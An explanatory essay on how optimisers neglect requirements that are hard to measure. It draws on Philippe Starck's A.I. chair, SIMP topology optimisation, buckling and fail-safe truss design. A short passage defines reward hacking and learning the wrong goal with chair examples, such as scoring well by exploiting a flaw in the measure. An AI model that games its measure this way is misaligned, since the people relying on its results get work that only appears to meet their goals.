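# How optimisers neglect requirements that are hard to measure, in automated design and in AI

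## A chair designed to use the least material

Optimisation is the search for the option that scores best on a stated measure. Engineers use it to make brackets and aircraft parts lighter, and AI developers use it to train language models, the systems behind chatbots. In both fields, someone must first specify what counts as better. Low weight is easy to specify, but comfort and beauty are much harder because people usually judge them by sitting and looking, and no instrument gives a reading that everyone accepts. The search improves only the quantities in its measure, within any limits its users set. Other qualities they want can be preserved if they happen to accompany improvements in those quantities, or if someone takes steps to protect them.

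The A.I. chair, a plastic chair with arms, is a small example of the problem. The French designer Philippe Starck, the Italian furniture maker Kartell and the software company Autodesk presented it in Milan in April 2019. Starck had worked with a prototype of Autodesk's generative design software, which produces many candidate shapes from the goals and limits that a user enters. In his launch text, Starck (2019) says he asked the program, "can you carry our body with the least amount of material possible?" A later version on his website mentions energy as well as material. The question doesn't include comfort or looks, but the longer brief in Autodesk's launch statement does. It called for a comfortable seat with simple, clean lines that was strong enough to pass certification.

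The first technical input was even narrower. In Balinski's *Artificial intelligence is helping furniture designers build a better chair* (2019), Mark Davis, Autodesk's head of design research, recalled that the team began with sketches in which Starck marked where the loads would fall. The team took its load cases (the sets of forces that a structure has to withstand) from a European safety standard for chairs, which Davis did not name. The software returned designs that used a lot of material, and many of their rounded, organic shapes did not appeal to Starck at all. Xconomy's *The Designer's AI Apprentice* (2019) showed one of the first versions and likened it to a cross between a church pew and a high chair.

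Starck's complaints that the chair was heavy and ugly probably had different causes. The brief asked for the least material, so a missing requirement does not explain the weight. Davis attributed it to mismatched expectations, and his account leaves open whether the first set-up already included a target for material. The ugliness is easier to explain, because a set of loads gives an optimiser no basis for preferring an elegant leg to a lumpy one of the same weight and strength.

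Fixing this took about 18 months, according to Balinski. Two people from Autodesk worked with Starck, a designer and a project manager from Starck's firm, and the team rejected hundreds of versions under his direction. Davis told Xconomy that the project needed several thousand iterations. Both figures could be right if Starck looked at only some of what the software produced. Towards the end the team had 13 families of designs. Starck chose one, and Xconomy reported that further simplifying and smoothing turned it into the final chair.

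Starck remembers a different turning point. In an interview with Bender, in *Can Anyone Do Starck Design?*, he said that the program calculated for two years and that he almost gave up. Then a scientist friend reminded him that the fingers of a foetus form as gaps open in a solid hand. The team set the program to remove material from a shape instead of building one up, and after that, he said, everything went fast. If he is right, the change in search method accounts for much of the progress that Davis credits to patient feedback. Both men had a stake in the story, and the feedback and the change in method may both have happened.

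### How each requirement entered

Strength was a fixed condition in the design. Autodesk's team could copy the forces a chair must survive into the software because a standards committee had already chosen them. The data sheet for Kartell's *A.I* lists the finished chair as compliant with three European standards, EN 16139, EN 1728 and EN 1022, though Kartell does not connect any of them with the load cases that Davis mentioned. The edition of EN 16139 published by SIST (2013), the Slovenian standards body, covers the safety, strength and durability of non-domestic seating for adults weighing up to 110 kg.

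A standard like this turns a vague aim into something a machine can check. The 2010 draft of EN 16139 says that seating should minimise the risk of injury to the user, then lists the conditions that meet this requirement. One is that accessible corners have a radius of at least 2 mm. Nobody can measure "risk of injury" from a drawing, but a program can find every corner with a radius below 2 mm. However, the conditions cover only the injuries that the committee had in mind.

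Starck's taste had not been written down as a standard. Autodesk's earlier partners in the car and aerospace industries had supplied exact engineering standards, but Starck brought a napkin sketch and expected the program to produce roughly what he imagined. Davis told Xconomy that Starck has a poetic way of expressing beauty and knows it when he sees it, which the software could not use. Starck therefore conveyed the look he wanted by judging good and bad examples, which Davis summed up as "More like this, less like that."

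It is unclear how much the software learned from those verdicts. Autodesk claimed that the system began to anticipate Starck's preferences. In the same statement, it said that Starck became more sensitive in how he described what he wanted. Better descriptions would improve the results even if the software had learned nothing about his taste, and Autodesk gave no figures that would separate the two effects. Kartell's Lorenza Luti told Traldi, in *Il design che si genera da solo*, that Starck supplied the main inputs, insisted on as little material as possible and refined the form, while the algorithm produced the angles, the curvatures and the upside-down V opening in the back by balancing structure, weight and material. Traldi remarked that the chair was unmistakably Starck's even from a distance.

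The partners knew that Kartell would make the chair by injection moulding, in which a machine forces molten plastic into a mould, and they also wanted chairs that stack. Yet Balinski reports that the team turned to manufacturing constraints only once the chair looked roughly right. One reason may be that the software initially had no rules for moulding, since Autodesk says this was the first project in which its generative design technology treated injection moulding as a constraint. Digital Engineering's *Getting Comfortable with AI-Assisted Design* reports that many other engineers found the recommended shapes impossible or impractical to produce before users could specify a manufacturing method.

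The sources contain little detail about comfort. Kartell's *The first chair created by artificial intelligence* lists a comfortable seat as part of the original brief, as does Autodesk. Hong (2020), in *Why Philippe Starck Designed A Chair For Kartell Using Artificial Intelligence*, adds that the chair was meant to be ergonomic. Davis comes closest to describing a procedure, saying in Xconomy that Starck concentrated on the parts of the back and arms that would need support in the right places. None of these accounts mentions a comfort score, a measurement of pressure on the body or a trial with sitters. Starck may have judged comfort by eye and experience, as he did appearance, but the sources do not establish that.

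Furniture standards would not have supplied the missing requirement for comfort. The European standard for domestic seating explicitly excludes ergonomics from its scope, according to BSI, the British standards body. BSI's *EN 16139:2025* (2025), which covers non-domestic chairs, recommends dimensions, but only in an informative annex that manufacturers need not follow. Following those dimensions would not guarantee comfort either, because a seat of the right height and depth can still be uncomfortable.

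The record of Autodesk's earlier chair experiment, the Elbo Chair of 2016, is similar. According to Digital Engineering, Autodesk announced that the software's version had 18% less volume than the original design, moved 90.4% less at the point of greatest displacement and had a 78.6% lower peak von Mises stress, which engineers use to predict when a material will start to deform permanently. All three numbers come from a structural simulation. They are good evidence that the chair became lighter and stiffer, but they don't show what it is like to sit in.

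### The terms

An *optimiser* is a procedure that searches among possible designs or behaviours for the one that scores best on a stated objective. The *objective* is the quantity it has to make as large or as small as possible, and a *constraint* is a condition that every acceptable solution must meet. A simplified version of the chair problem has one objective and one family of constraints. Let *x* stand for a design, *m*(*x*) for the amount of material in it, and *s*ₖ(*x*) for the highest stress anywhere in the chair under load case *k*. The task is then:

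minimise *m*(*x*), subject to *s*ₖ(*x*) ≤ *s*ₘₐₓ for every load case *k*.

(The real software was more elaborate. Kartell describes a multi-objective algorithm, one that pursues several goals at once.)

Every gram that the optimiser saves improves the score, however many it has already saved, but strength beyond the limit does not. Because extra strength usually requires material, the optimiser tends to remove it until some part of the chair is close to the limit. A constraint therefore protects a requirement only up to the level that somebody specified.

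An *attribute* is any property of the result that the user cares about, whether or not it appears in the problem. Weight, strength, comfort, colour and ease of stacking are attributes of a chair. An *omitted requirement* is an attribute that appears in neither the objective nor the constraints, such as comfort in the problem above. Suppose two designs both pass the load cases, but one is pleasant to sit on and the other is painful. The optimiser ranks them equally if they contain the same amount of material, and chooses the painful one if it is 50 grams lighter.

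An optimiser accounts for a requirement only if it is included in the problem being solved, even if people mention it in a press release or a conversation. Comfort could have been in the brief, and in Starck's mind throughout, and still have been missing from the calculation. In that case, the chair's comfort depended on luck and on Starck, who could reject an uncomfortable design.

A *proxy* is a measurable quantity that someone optimises in place of what they want. The amount of material is itself a proxy. Few buyers want a chair with little plastic for its own sake, and Kartell presents saving material as a way to reduce cost and waste and, ultimately, to help the environment. For most designs, using less material serves these goals. It may not if the lighter shape needs a much more expensive mould, or wears out sooner and has to be replaced. A proxy can thus fail even when the list of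 requirements is complete, because one requirement does not quite match the goal it stands for.

### Why requirements go missing

Sometimes nobody can measure a requirement well. In Starck's project, for example, he could say which of two chairs looked better, but he could not give Autodesk a formula for ranking new designs by appearance. A requirement like this, which people judge without instruments, is a *qualitative requirement*.

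In other cases a measurement is possible but impractical. A furniture maker could learn a good deal about comfort by moulding each candidate and having fifty people sit in it for an hour, but not with several thousand candidates. A computer can calculate the stresses in every one. Writing a requirement into software also takes work, even when experts understand it perfectly. Davis told Balinski that Autodesk was working through the constraints for different manufacturing methods. It learned about milling by working with the Mercedes Formula 1 team, and about casting thin walls by working on a lander concept for NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. Until Autodesk had done that work for a given method, the program left out that method's constraints, however well the people in the workshop knew them.

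The remaining reason is that nobody thought of the requirement. Such oversights leave no trace in a project's records, so this example is invented. A team that pictured its chair only indoors might design a seat that collects rainwater. A larger budget for measurement would not help that team, because it would not know what to measure. From outside, such an oversight can look deliberate. Somebody at Kartell had certainly thought of people standing on the A.I. chair or using it as a ladder, because the company warns buyers against both and disclaims liability.

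Omission differs from two other failures that writers on AI often discuss alongside it. *Reward hacking* means scoring well by exploiting a flaw in the measure instead of doing the intended task, for example by using wire-thin chair legs that an error in the stress calculation rates as strong. A system *learns the wrong goal* when the training feedback is correct but the system acquires a different aim that scores equally well in training. This would happen if software trained on Starck's verdicts learned to aim for white chairs because the ones he approved happened to be white. With an omission, the measure can be accurate and the optimiser can do exactly what its users asked, but the users left out a requirement.

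The omission need not make the result bad. Let *U*(*x*) be the *true utility* of a design, meaning its value to the user with every attribute counted. If *U* is higher for the optimiser's design than for the one the user would otherwise have had, the user has still gained, though less than a complete objective would have allowed. If *U* is lower, the user would have done better without the optimiser. Using less plastic might leave a chair's comfort unchanged, improve it if a thinner back gives a little under the sitter's weight, or reduce it if the seat becomes so narrow that its edge digs into the thighs. The published accounts of the A.I. chair contain no figures that show which of these happened. The same question of when an omission does harm, and how much, applies to bridges and language models.

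## How the software decides where material goes

Topology optimisation computes where to put material within a space so that it carries given loads. An engineer marks out the space, enters the supports and forces, and limits the amount of material. The result is often a web of struts that nobody drew. *Topology Optimization for Computational Fabrication* (Wu, 2019) shows the Bone Chair by the designer Joris Laarman and lists such organic shapes as a by-product of lightweight design.

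The field dates from 1988, when Martin Bendsøe and Noboru Kikuchi introduced a way of treating the material in each small region as a composite. *STORX* (2026), which presents an open-source program for the field, gives this date and describes Bendsøe's next method, SIMP (Solid Isotropic Material with Penalization), as the dominant practical approach. Autodesk's prototype may have worked differently. Starck's story about removing material from a solid shape is closer to evolutionary structural optimisation, a 1993 method that removes material according to stress or energy.

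The chair problem in the previous section minimised material subject to a limit on stress. The textbook version of SIMP instead fixes the amount of material and searches for the stiffest way to arrange it.

### One pass through the loop

*A 99 line topology optimization code written in Matlab* (Sigmund, 2001) presents a complete SIMP program. Its default problem is a beam that rests on its two ends and carries a load in the middle. The two halves mirror each other, so the program models only one half, as a grid of 60 by 20 square elements. Each element *e* has a density ρₑ between 0 (empty) and 1 (solid). In this example the material may fill half the space, and the program starts by giving every element a density of 0.5. It never lets a density reach zero, because the equations could then become unsolvable.

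Each point in a moulded chair is either plastic or air, so the final design should have few half-dense elements. SIMP discourages them with a power law. If *E*₀ is the stiffness of the solid material, an element of density ρₑ has stiffness ρₑᵖ*E*₀, and *p* is usually 3. SOLIDWORKS's *SIMP Method for Topology Optimization*, the documentation for a commercial design program, recommends this value on the basis of numerical experiments. With *p* = 3, an element of density 0.5 uses half the material of a solid one but has only an eighth of its stiffness. Two such elements side by side use as much material as one solid element but are only a quarter as stiff, so the search usually does better by filling one and emptying the other.

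The program then calculates how the structure deforms. It solves the equation **Ku** = **F**, in which **F** lists the forces, **u** lists how far each grid point moves, and **K** combines the stiffness of all the elements. From this it computes the *compliance*, the work done by the loads as the structure deforms:

*c* = **F**ᵀ**u** = Σₑ ρₑᵖ **u**ₑᵀ**k**₀**u**ₑ

Here **u**ₑ holds the movements of the element's corners and **k**₀ is the stiffness matrix of a solid element. In words, the program multiplies each force by the distance that its point of application moves and adds up the results. (A load applied gradually does half this much work, but the factor of a half does not affect which design is best.) Low compliance means high stiffness. The full task is:

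minimise *c*, subject to Σₑ ρₑ*v*ₑ ≤ *f V*₀

where *v*ₑ is the volume of an element, *V*₀ the volume of the whole space and *f* the fraction that material may fill. Sigmund's program uses exactly this amount of material, while Ferrari and Sigmund (2020), in *A new generation 99 line Matlab code for compliance Topology Optimization*, treat it as an upper limit. This makes little difference, because adding material never makes the structure less stiff under fixed loads, and the search therefore uses all it can get.

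To decide which elements should gain material, the program computes how the compliance would respond to a small change in each density. This is the *sensitivity*:

∂*c*/∂ρₑ = −*p* ρₑᵖ⁻¹ **u**ₑᵀ**k**₀**u**ₑ

The formula comes from differentiating **Ku** = **F** with the forces held constant. It needs only the movements the program has already calculated, so solving the equation once gives the sensitivities of all 1,200 elements. The minus sign means that adding material lowers compliance. The reduction is large where the loads deform an element a lot and zero where they don't deform it.

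The program now moves material. It compares each element's benefit with a common threshold λ:

*B*ₑ = −(∂*c*/∂ρₑ) / (λ *v*ₑ)

and multiplies the element's density by the square root of *B*ₑ. An element with *B*ₑ above 1 gains material, and one with *B*ₑ below 1 loses it. The program adjusts λ until the total comes to the permitted volume. A cap prevents any density from changing too much in one pass; Hofer and Wehrle, in *The influence of uncertain loading on topology-optimized designs*, set it at 0.2. Suppose an element has density 0.5. If *B*ₑ is 1.44, its density rises to 0.6. If *B*ₑ is 0.25, the formula gives 0.25, but the cap stops the fall at 0.3.

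Before this update, the program blends each element's sensitivity with those of its neighbours within a set radius. Without this filter, the result can contain patches in which solid and empty elements alternate like the squares of a chessboard. These patches are a small case of reward hacking, because nobody could manufacture them and, as Hofer and Wehrle explain, the calculation overstates their stiffness.

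The program repeats the whole sequence with the new densities. Sigmund's version stops when the densities change by less than 1% from one pass to the next, a criterion he calls "sloppy".

### Why an omitted requirement has no influence

The update depends on each element's density and volume, its deformation under the listed loads, and a few numerical settings. Suppose the user also cares about comfort, which depends on the shape in some complicated way. Comfort isn't part of the compliance or the volume limit, so it doesn't affect their derivatives. If the same shapes were twice as comfortable, or painful, the program would still go through the same sequence of designs and stop at the same one.

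A poorly formulated problem can thus produce what the textbook *Engineering Design Optimization* (2022) calls the "right answer to the wrong question".

This most affects material that carries none of the listed loads. If the space for a chair includes room for an armrest but the engineer enters no force on it, the elements there hardly deform, so their *B*ₑ is close to zero. The calculation can't distinguish a useful armrest from waste, so it lowers their density from 0.5 to 0.3, then to 0.1, and on the third pass to the minimum.

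Loads can also be omitted requirements. Sigmund optimised a beam fixed to a wall at one end, first for a single downward force at the free end and then for that force and a separate upward one. To include the upward force, he made the objective the sum of the two compliances, which took three extra lines of code and a few small edits. The program produced a different structure using the same space and amount of material.

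Hofer and Wehrle studied what happens when the loads are uncertain. They optimised a thin beam, 60 mm long, 20 mm high and 4 mm thick, for a downward force of 1 newton, then added small forces in other directions and optimised it again. A sideways force greatly changed the optimised shape. According to their figures, a sideways force of 0.25 newtons raised the compliance from about 50 to about 95 newton-millimetres, even though the program had redesigned the beam to allow for it.

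Hofer and Wehrle also derived a quick check, a formula for how strongly the compliance responds to a small change in each force. For the original beam, it gave about 101 for the vertical force and only 0.02 for the sideways one. The second figure suggests that sideways forces hardly matter, but it is correct only for a vanishingly small sideways force. A flat beam under a vertical load does not bend sideways, so compliance barely changes as a sideways force is first added, then rises steeply as the force grows. When they started from a diagonal load that already had a sideways part, the same formula gave 951. The check therefore worked well only for loads that somebody had already listed.

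A user can protect a feature without describing its purpose. Sigmund's program can hold chosen elements empty, for example to leave a hole for a pipe, and Ferrari and Sigmund's can also hold elements solid. The update does not change these elements, so a designer can preserve a seat surface or an armrest by marking its position, but only if they think to do so. In Instructables' *Week 5*, a student describes making a chair with generative design software and marking too few "obstacles", the regions that must stay empty. The software built part of the structure on top of the seat because the first set-up omitted an obvious requirement, space for the sitter. *Design Optimized*, a guide to a textbook on optimal design, calls leaving something out "the easiest and most common mistake" in setting up a problem.

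### A seat and a backrest

The list of inputs can be short. For a chair described on the design-competition site AWRD, the makers entered approximate dimensions, a material (ABS plastic), the positions of the legs, and loads of 130 kg on the seat and 56 kg on the backrest. They built a chair from the resulting shape and reported that it passed a load test. If they had forgotten to enter the backrest load, nothing in the calculation would have required a backrest.

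A small invented example shows how the outcome depends on that number. One unit of material is split between a seat, which gets *x*, and a backrest, which gets *y*, so *x* + *y* = 1. Each part bends less the more material it has, and the software minimises

1/*x* + *w*/*y*

where *w* is the weight given to leaning back. At the best split, moving a sliver of material from one part to the other brings no net gain. The seat would lose 1/*x*² per unit of material moved and the backrest would gain *w*/*y*². Setting these equal gives *y* = *x*√*w*, so the backrest's share is √*w*/(1 + √*w*).

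| Weight on leaning back (*w*) | Seat's share (*x*) | Backrest's share (*y*) | Flexibility of seat (1/*x*) | Flexibility of backrest (1/*y*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.04 | 5/6 | 1/6 | 1.2 | 6 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | no backrest |

The weight has a physical meaning. Doubling a force also doubles the distance that the part moves, so compliance grows with the square of the force. A weight of 0.04 therefore corresponds to leaning back with a fifth of the force on the seat. With AWRD's two loads, this simple model would give the backrest 56/186 of the material, or about 30%. (The real chair had a more complicated shape, and its split may have been quite different.)

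When *w* is cut from 1 to 0.04, a 25-fold reduction, the backrest still keeps a third of its material. A thin backrest is very flexible, so a little extra material stiffens it a great deal, and the software leaves some there for any weight above zero. At *w* = 0, stiffening the backrest no longer counts, so the software moves the backrest's remaining material, a sixth of the total, to the seat. This reduces the seat's flexibility from 1.2 to 1, an improvement that a sitter might not notice.

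The software does the same calculation whether leaning back has a weight of zero because the user is indifferent to it, because the engineer forgot to enter the load, or because the engineer had no figure for it.

### Padding, colour and ease of carrying

The optimiser removes the backrest because its material could stiffen the seat instead. Other attributes left out of the score may fare differently, depending on whether the changes that improve the score worsen them, improve them or leave them unchanged.

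Suppose software minimises the weight of a chair and can vary its padding, colour and frame. Padding competes with the objective because foam adds weight, so the search removes all of it unless a constraint requires some. Colour has no effect on weight, ignoring small differences between pigments, so the result depends on a default setting or on which option the program tried first. The user may not like the colour, but further optimisation does not make it steadily worse. Ease of carrying improves without being specified, because a lighter chair is easier to lift, although this could stop if the lighter frame became awkward to hold.

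Of the three, the optimiser systematically works against only padding. A list of omitted requirements is therefore a poor guide to how much harm an optimiser will do. Omitting padding alone can ruin the chair, even though omitting many attributes like colour may matter little to the user.

Designs that look different can score almost equally well. *Simplifying deflation for non-convex optimization* (2022) tested a method that finds several designs for one problem by constraining each new design to look different from those already found. On a standard beam and a truss, the method produced visibly different designs that were all close to the best score. *Diverse Topology Optimization using Modulated Neural Fields* (2025) obtained a similar variety by training a neural network to generate many near-optimal shapes for the same loads. A user could choose the best-looking of such designs and lose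 very little stiffness, but an optimiser that returns only one design selects it without regard to appearance.

A numerical setting can instead affect whether the user receives a delicate web or a few thick bars. Hofer and Wehrle's filter is meant to suppress chessboard patterns, but widening its radius also made the beam more compact, with fewer branches.

Asking for a particular style can cause a larger loss of stiffness. *Topology Optimization with Text-Guided Stylization* (2023) combined SIMP's goal of low compliance with a score for how well the structure matched a described style. Compliance was about 20% higher for a bridge, 31% for an L-shaped bracket and 40% for a beam than in structures optimised for compliance alone. These three examples from one method show that matching a style can reduce stiffness, but they don't establish how large the loss is in general, and it will depend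 on the style. Without the style score, the search would produce the stiffer structures and the style would be lost.

### How the safety margin disappears

The simplified chair problem in the previous section did not reward strength beyond the stress limit, and a single leg shows how much safety margin can be lost as a result. Suppose the leg carries 1,000 newtons and its plastic fails at a stress of 40 N/mm². A furniture maker who draws the leg by eye might give it a cross-section of 80 mm². The stress is then 12.5 N/mm², less than a third of the failure stress.

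An optimiser that minimises material under a stress limit of 40 reduces the leg to 25 mm², which leaves no margin. *Design Optimized* notes that the best design often lies on the boundary of what the constraints allow, because objectives such as weight tend to keep improving in one direction. If the sitter rocks back and raises the force by 30%, the stress reaches 52 and the leg breaks. The same force would produce a stress of about 16 in the hand-drawn leg.

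The engineer can keep a margin by setting a lower stress limit. With a limit of 20 instead of 40, the optimiser stops at 50 mm², and rocking back produces a stress of 26, which the plastic can bear.

Minimising compliance with a fixed amount of material has a similar effect, although the total weight does not fall. The software moves material from lightly loaded parts to places where it reduces compliance more under the listed loads. In a chair designed by hand, some of that material might have carried an unexpected load, kept a thin part from buckling or held the chair up after another part broke. The standard problem also omits strength, because it sets no limit on stress.

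## Safety properties missing from the objective

A stress limit alone would not make a chair leg safe, because a slender leg can bend sideways and collapse under a small load, which is called *buckling*. Suppose a steel leg 450 mm long carries 1,000 newtons straight down its length, and the steel can bear 250 N/mm². An optimiser that minimises material under this limit reduces the leg's cross-section to 1,000/250 = 4 mm², which is a solid rod about 2.3 mm thick.

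Euler's formula gives the load at which a perfectly straight rod buckles:

*P*ₘₐₓ = π²*EI*/*L*²

Here *E* is the stiffness of the material (210,000 N/mm² for steel) and *L* is the length. *I* is the second moment of area, which is larger the further the material lies from the centre of the rod. In this form the formula assumes pinned ends, which can rotate but not move sideways. A solid round rod with cross-section *A* has *I* = *A*²/4π, so the 4 mm² leg has an *I* of 1.27 mm⁴ and

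*P*ₘₐₓ = 9.87 × 210,000 × 1.27 / 450² ≈ 13 newtons.

That is the weight of about 1.3 kg. Clamping both ends so they could not rotate would quadruple this to 52 newtons, which is still far too little.

Solving the formula for *I* gives the value the leg needs to carry 1,000 newtons, which is 1,000 × 450² / (9.87 × 210,000) ≈ 97.7 mm⁴. This requires a cross-section of 35 mm², or a rod about 6.7 mm thick, which uses nearly nine times as much material as the first one.

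Neither of the optimisation problems in the previous sections would reveal the danger. The thin rod meets the stress limit exactly. The SIMP program finds the compliance using the equation **Ku** = **F**. In this equation, a straight rod loaded along its length only gets shorter, and this rod shortens by about half a millimetre.

Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On improving buckling resistance in structural topology optimization*, found the same failure in a computed design. They looked for the stiffest way to support a load pressing down on a rectangular space, using enough material to fill a quarter of it. The result was a simple column. Its *buckling load factor*, the multiple of the applied load at which a structure buckles, was 0.89, so it would have collapsed before it took the full load. They then maximised this factor instead, using the same amount of material. One method reached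 9.21 and another 11.63, both by replacing the column with two bars joined by thin cross-members. The column was therefore unsafe because of how its material was arranged, and the same material could have carried roughly ten times as much load.

### Small imperfections

An engineer who notices the problem can add Euler's formula as a constraint. If the software can also make the leg hollow, it can satisfy the new constraint without extra material. A tube 14 mm across with a cross-section of 4 mm² has the same *I* as the 6.7 mm rod, so it too buckles at 1,000 newtons. Its wall is about 0.09 mm thick, similar to the side of a drinks can. Neither constraint rules out a wall so thin that a kick could dent it.

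The tube has a less obvious weakness as well. No real leg is perfectly straight. If this one bows by a distance *b* at mid-height, the load bends it as well as compressing it, and the highest stress is approximately

*P*/*A* + *P b r* / (*I*(1 − *P*/*P*ₘₐₓ))

where *r* is the outer radius. The second term grows without limit as the load approaches *P*ₘₐₓ. Take a bow of 0.45 mm, a thousandth of the leg's length. The stress in the solid rod reaches 250 N/mm² at a load of about 935 newtons, but in the tube it does so at about 700. The same small defect costs the rod about 6% of its capacity and the tube 30%.

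The difference arises because the tube uses less material. When the solid rod carries 1,000 newtons, the stress from compression alone is only 29 N/mm², which leaves a large margin for bending stress. A perfectly straight tube would reach its stress limit and its buckling load at the same time, so it has no margin for bending stress.

*Dangers of structural optimization*, a paper from 1974, argued that optimisation tends to produce designs that are sensitive to small imperfections. The tube shows one way this can happen. Material that protects against one kind of failure is wasted if another kind would destroy the structure first, so the search removes it until several kinds of failure would occur at the same load. Thompson and Hunt (1977), in *A bifurcation theory for the instabilities of optimization and design*, analysed such instabilities using the mathematics of sudden changes in a system's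 behaviour. Fairclough, He and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive topology optimization of fail-safe truss structures*, recall an earlier version of the idea in an 1858 poem by Holmes, about a carriage whose weakest part was as strong as the rest and which lasted a hundred years before falling apart all at once.

A structure can buckle into many shapes, or *modes*, each at its own load. *Towards solving large scale topology optimization problems with buckling constraints* (2019) lists the clustering of many modes as optimisation progresses as one of the field's unsolved difficulties. When the design contains many thin bars, the number of modes that matter grows so quickly that the software can't include them all. The paper's method concentrates on modes that involve the whole structure, so somebody has to decide which of the others can safely be ignored.

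A safety factor deals with some of this. An engineer who designed the tube for 1,500 newtons and never loaded it beyond 1,000 would have covered the loss from the bow. But a factor that worked well for solid legs, which lose 6%, could be too small for an optimised leg. Some recent methods include the danger in the optimisation problem instead. *Optimization of the initial post-buckling response of trusses and frames* (2025) concerns how a structure behaves just after it buckles, and *Bayesian buckling load optimisation for structures with geometric uncertainties* (2025) treats the exact shape of the structure as uncertain.

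### Losing one bar

Structures also have to cope with damage. *A review & critique of optimal fail-safe structural design* (Whiteside, Fairclough and Rigby, 2025) defines a *fail-safe* structure as one that can still meet its design requirements after a certain portion of it is damaged. Aircraft designers rely on this principle. In 2010 a Qantas A380 landed safely in Singapore after an engine broke apart and severely damaged the aircraft.

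Zhou and Fleury illustrated the conflict with optimisation in 2016, using a truss of three bars. The bars hang from a rigid support and meet at a point 50 mm below it. The middle bar is vertical and the outer two slope at 45 degrees. A force of 1,000 newtons pulls the point sideways, and the bars may contain 1,000 mm³ of material in total. (They gave no units, but newtons and millimetres fit the stiffness they used, which is that of steel.)

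While the truss is intact, the two diagonals each carry 707 newtons, one in tension and the other in compression. Their vertical forces cancel out, so the loaded point moves straight sideways and the middle bar hardly changes length. The bar's sensitivity is therefore zero, so software that minimises compliance removes it.

To obtain a fail-safe design, Zhou and Fleury changed the objective. The software calculated the compliance three times, each time with a different bar missing, and minimised the worst result.

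| Design and condition | Left bar (mm²) | Middle bar (mm²) | Right bar (mm²) | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, intact | 7.07 | 0 | 7.07 | 47.60 |
| Standard, one diagonal lost | 0 | 0 | 7.07 | cannot carry the load |
| Fail-safe, intact | 5.22 | 5.22 | 5.22 | 64.42 |
| Fail-safe, middle bar lost | 5.22 | 0 | 5.22 | 64.42 |
| Fail-safe, one diagonal lost | 0 | 5.22 | 5.22 | 174.00 |

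The fail-safe truss is about 35% more flexible in normal use, but it can still carry the load if any one bar breaks, although losing a diagonal makes it 2.7 times as flexible as before. If a bar broke in the standard truss, the single remaining bar would swing towards the force, and thicker bars would not prevent this. The fail-safe truss depends for its safety on a bar that carries no load until another one breaks, so that bar has no value in a calculation that covers only the intact truss.

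Compliance is still a proxy here, because the real requirement concerns stress. When a diagonal fails, the force in the other doubles to 1,414 newtons, and the stress in a bar of 5.22 mm² rises to 271 N/mm², above the 250 N/mm² limit of steel like the chair leg's. Zhou and Fleury knew this, and chose compliance because it makes the problem simpler and easier for others to reproduce.

Fairclough and colleagues sized the same layout for strength. The lightest design needs a volume of 2*FL*/σ if no bar is damaged, where *F* is the force, *L* is the distance from the point to the support and σ is the strength of the material. A design that can lose any one bar needs 5*FL*/σ, two and a half times as much. With a strength of 250 N/mm², this second design needs exactly the 1,000 mm³ that Zhou and Fleury allowed. The diagonals have cross-sections of 5.66 mm² and the middle bar 4 mm², and after a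 diagonal fails, both remaining bars are exactly at the limit. The same amount of material can therefore pass or fail the strength test, depending on which measure of damage the software minimised.

### Why measurable properties are left out

Engineers can calculate whether a truss would survive the loss of a bar, but standard software still leaves this check out, partly because the calculation has to be repeated so often.

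The sensitivities that make the SIMP program fast describe small changes and do not predict what happens when a whole piece disappears, so each damaged version of the structure needs its own analysis. Whiteside and colleagues trace the first method for continuous material to Jansen and co-workers in 2014. In that method, the software erases a small square patch and repeats this at every position in the grid. For a grid like Sigmund's, with 1,200 elements, that could mean more than a thousand analyses in each pass instead of one.

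The number of cases to test grows faster still when bars can fail in combination. A truss with 20 bars has 20 ways to lose one bar but 190 ways to lose two. Fairclough and colleagues cite a calculation by Stolpe for a truss with up to 272 bars. It took 193 seconds when the software tested the loss of each bar alone, and more than three and a half hours when it tested the loss of every pair.

An engineer can check a finished truss by removing its bars one at a time. This check is also hard to define in topology optimisation, because the bars emerge only as the calculation proceeds and there are none to remove at the start.

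Erasing patches avoids this problem, but someone has to choose their size and position. Zhou and Fleury placed the patches side by side with no overlap. For one beam, they needed 108 patches, compared with 7,701 in Jansen's method, and the two designs had similar spare load paths. For a three-dimensional control arm with 327,493 elements, they used 45 blocks in the first layer and estimated that placing a block at every position would have required more than 200,000.

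This saving leaves some failures untested. If a bar is as thick as a block is wide and runs along a line where four blocks meet, each block removes only a quarter of its cross-section, so three-quarters of the bar always survives. Zhou and Fleury expected optimisers to exploit this by putting material at the junctions. Adding a second layer of blocks, shifted by half a block in each direction, reduces the surviving share to at most a half. They also expected the need for stiffness to limit the problem, because the places where material best survives the test are rarely the best places to carry a load. In their examples, the software mostly formed several smaller members where the standard design had one large one.

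A similar gap exists in truss design, where it is worse. Fairclough and colleagues let the software choose from many more possible bars, while still requiring the truss to survive the loss of any one bar. The software replaced each of the original two bars with a bundle of thin ones lying almost side by side, instead of adding a separate load path.

A bundle of *n* equal bars that must remain strong enough after losing one needs *n*/(*n* − 1) times the material of a single bar. Two bars per bundle double the material, which is less than the two and a half times that the three-bar design needed. With 10 bars the extra is 11%, and with 100 it is 1%. When Fairclough and colleagues extrapolated their results to an unlimited number of bars, the volume came within 0.07% of the volume of the unprotected design.

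Whether this is reward hacking depends on what the test was for. Fairclough and colleagues point out that bundles may be an efficient way to guard against fracture, because a crack in one bar doesn't spread to its neighbour. A vehicle or an explosion, however, would destroy the whole bundle, so they replaced the rule with a damage circle, in which all the bars that pass through the circle fail together. Bars then protect one another only if they are some distance apart. The largest problems they solved had 16,290 possible bars and 16,291 damage cases. They started with a few of each and added others only when the current design required them.

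Neural networks can also save time, but the resulting designs are less safe than those from the traditional fail-safe method. *Fail-safe topology optimization using artificial neural networks* (2026) describes a network that converts ordinary stiff designs into fail-safe ones. It cut the computing time per design by about 85% compared with the traditional method, not counting the extensive initial work of producing examples and training the network. After damage, the compliance of its designs was typically 96% lower than that of the ordinary designs, but 85% higher than that of designs from the traditional method. The results also worsened as problems differed more from the training examples. A user without time to run the full method would still do much better with the network than with a design that ignores damage.

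### Can engineers fix it later?

Defenders of the simple models can reply that nobody builds the optimiser's raw output. Fairclough and colleagues explain that detailed analyses of damaged structures can take hours each, which is too slow for a search that needs thousands of them. They recommend using a simplified model for the search and more advanced methods to verify the design, especially in the detailed design phase.

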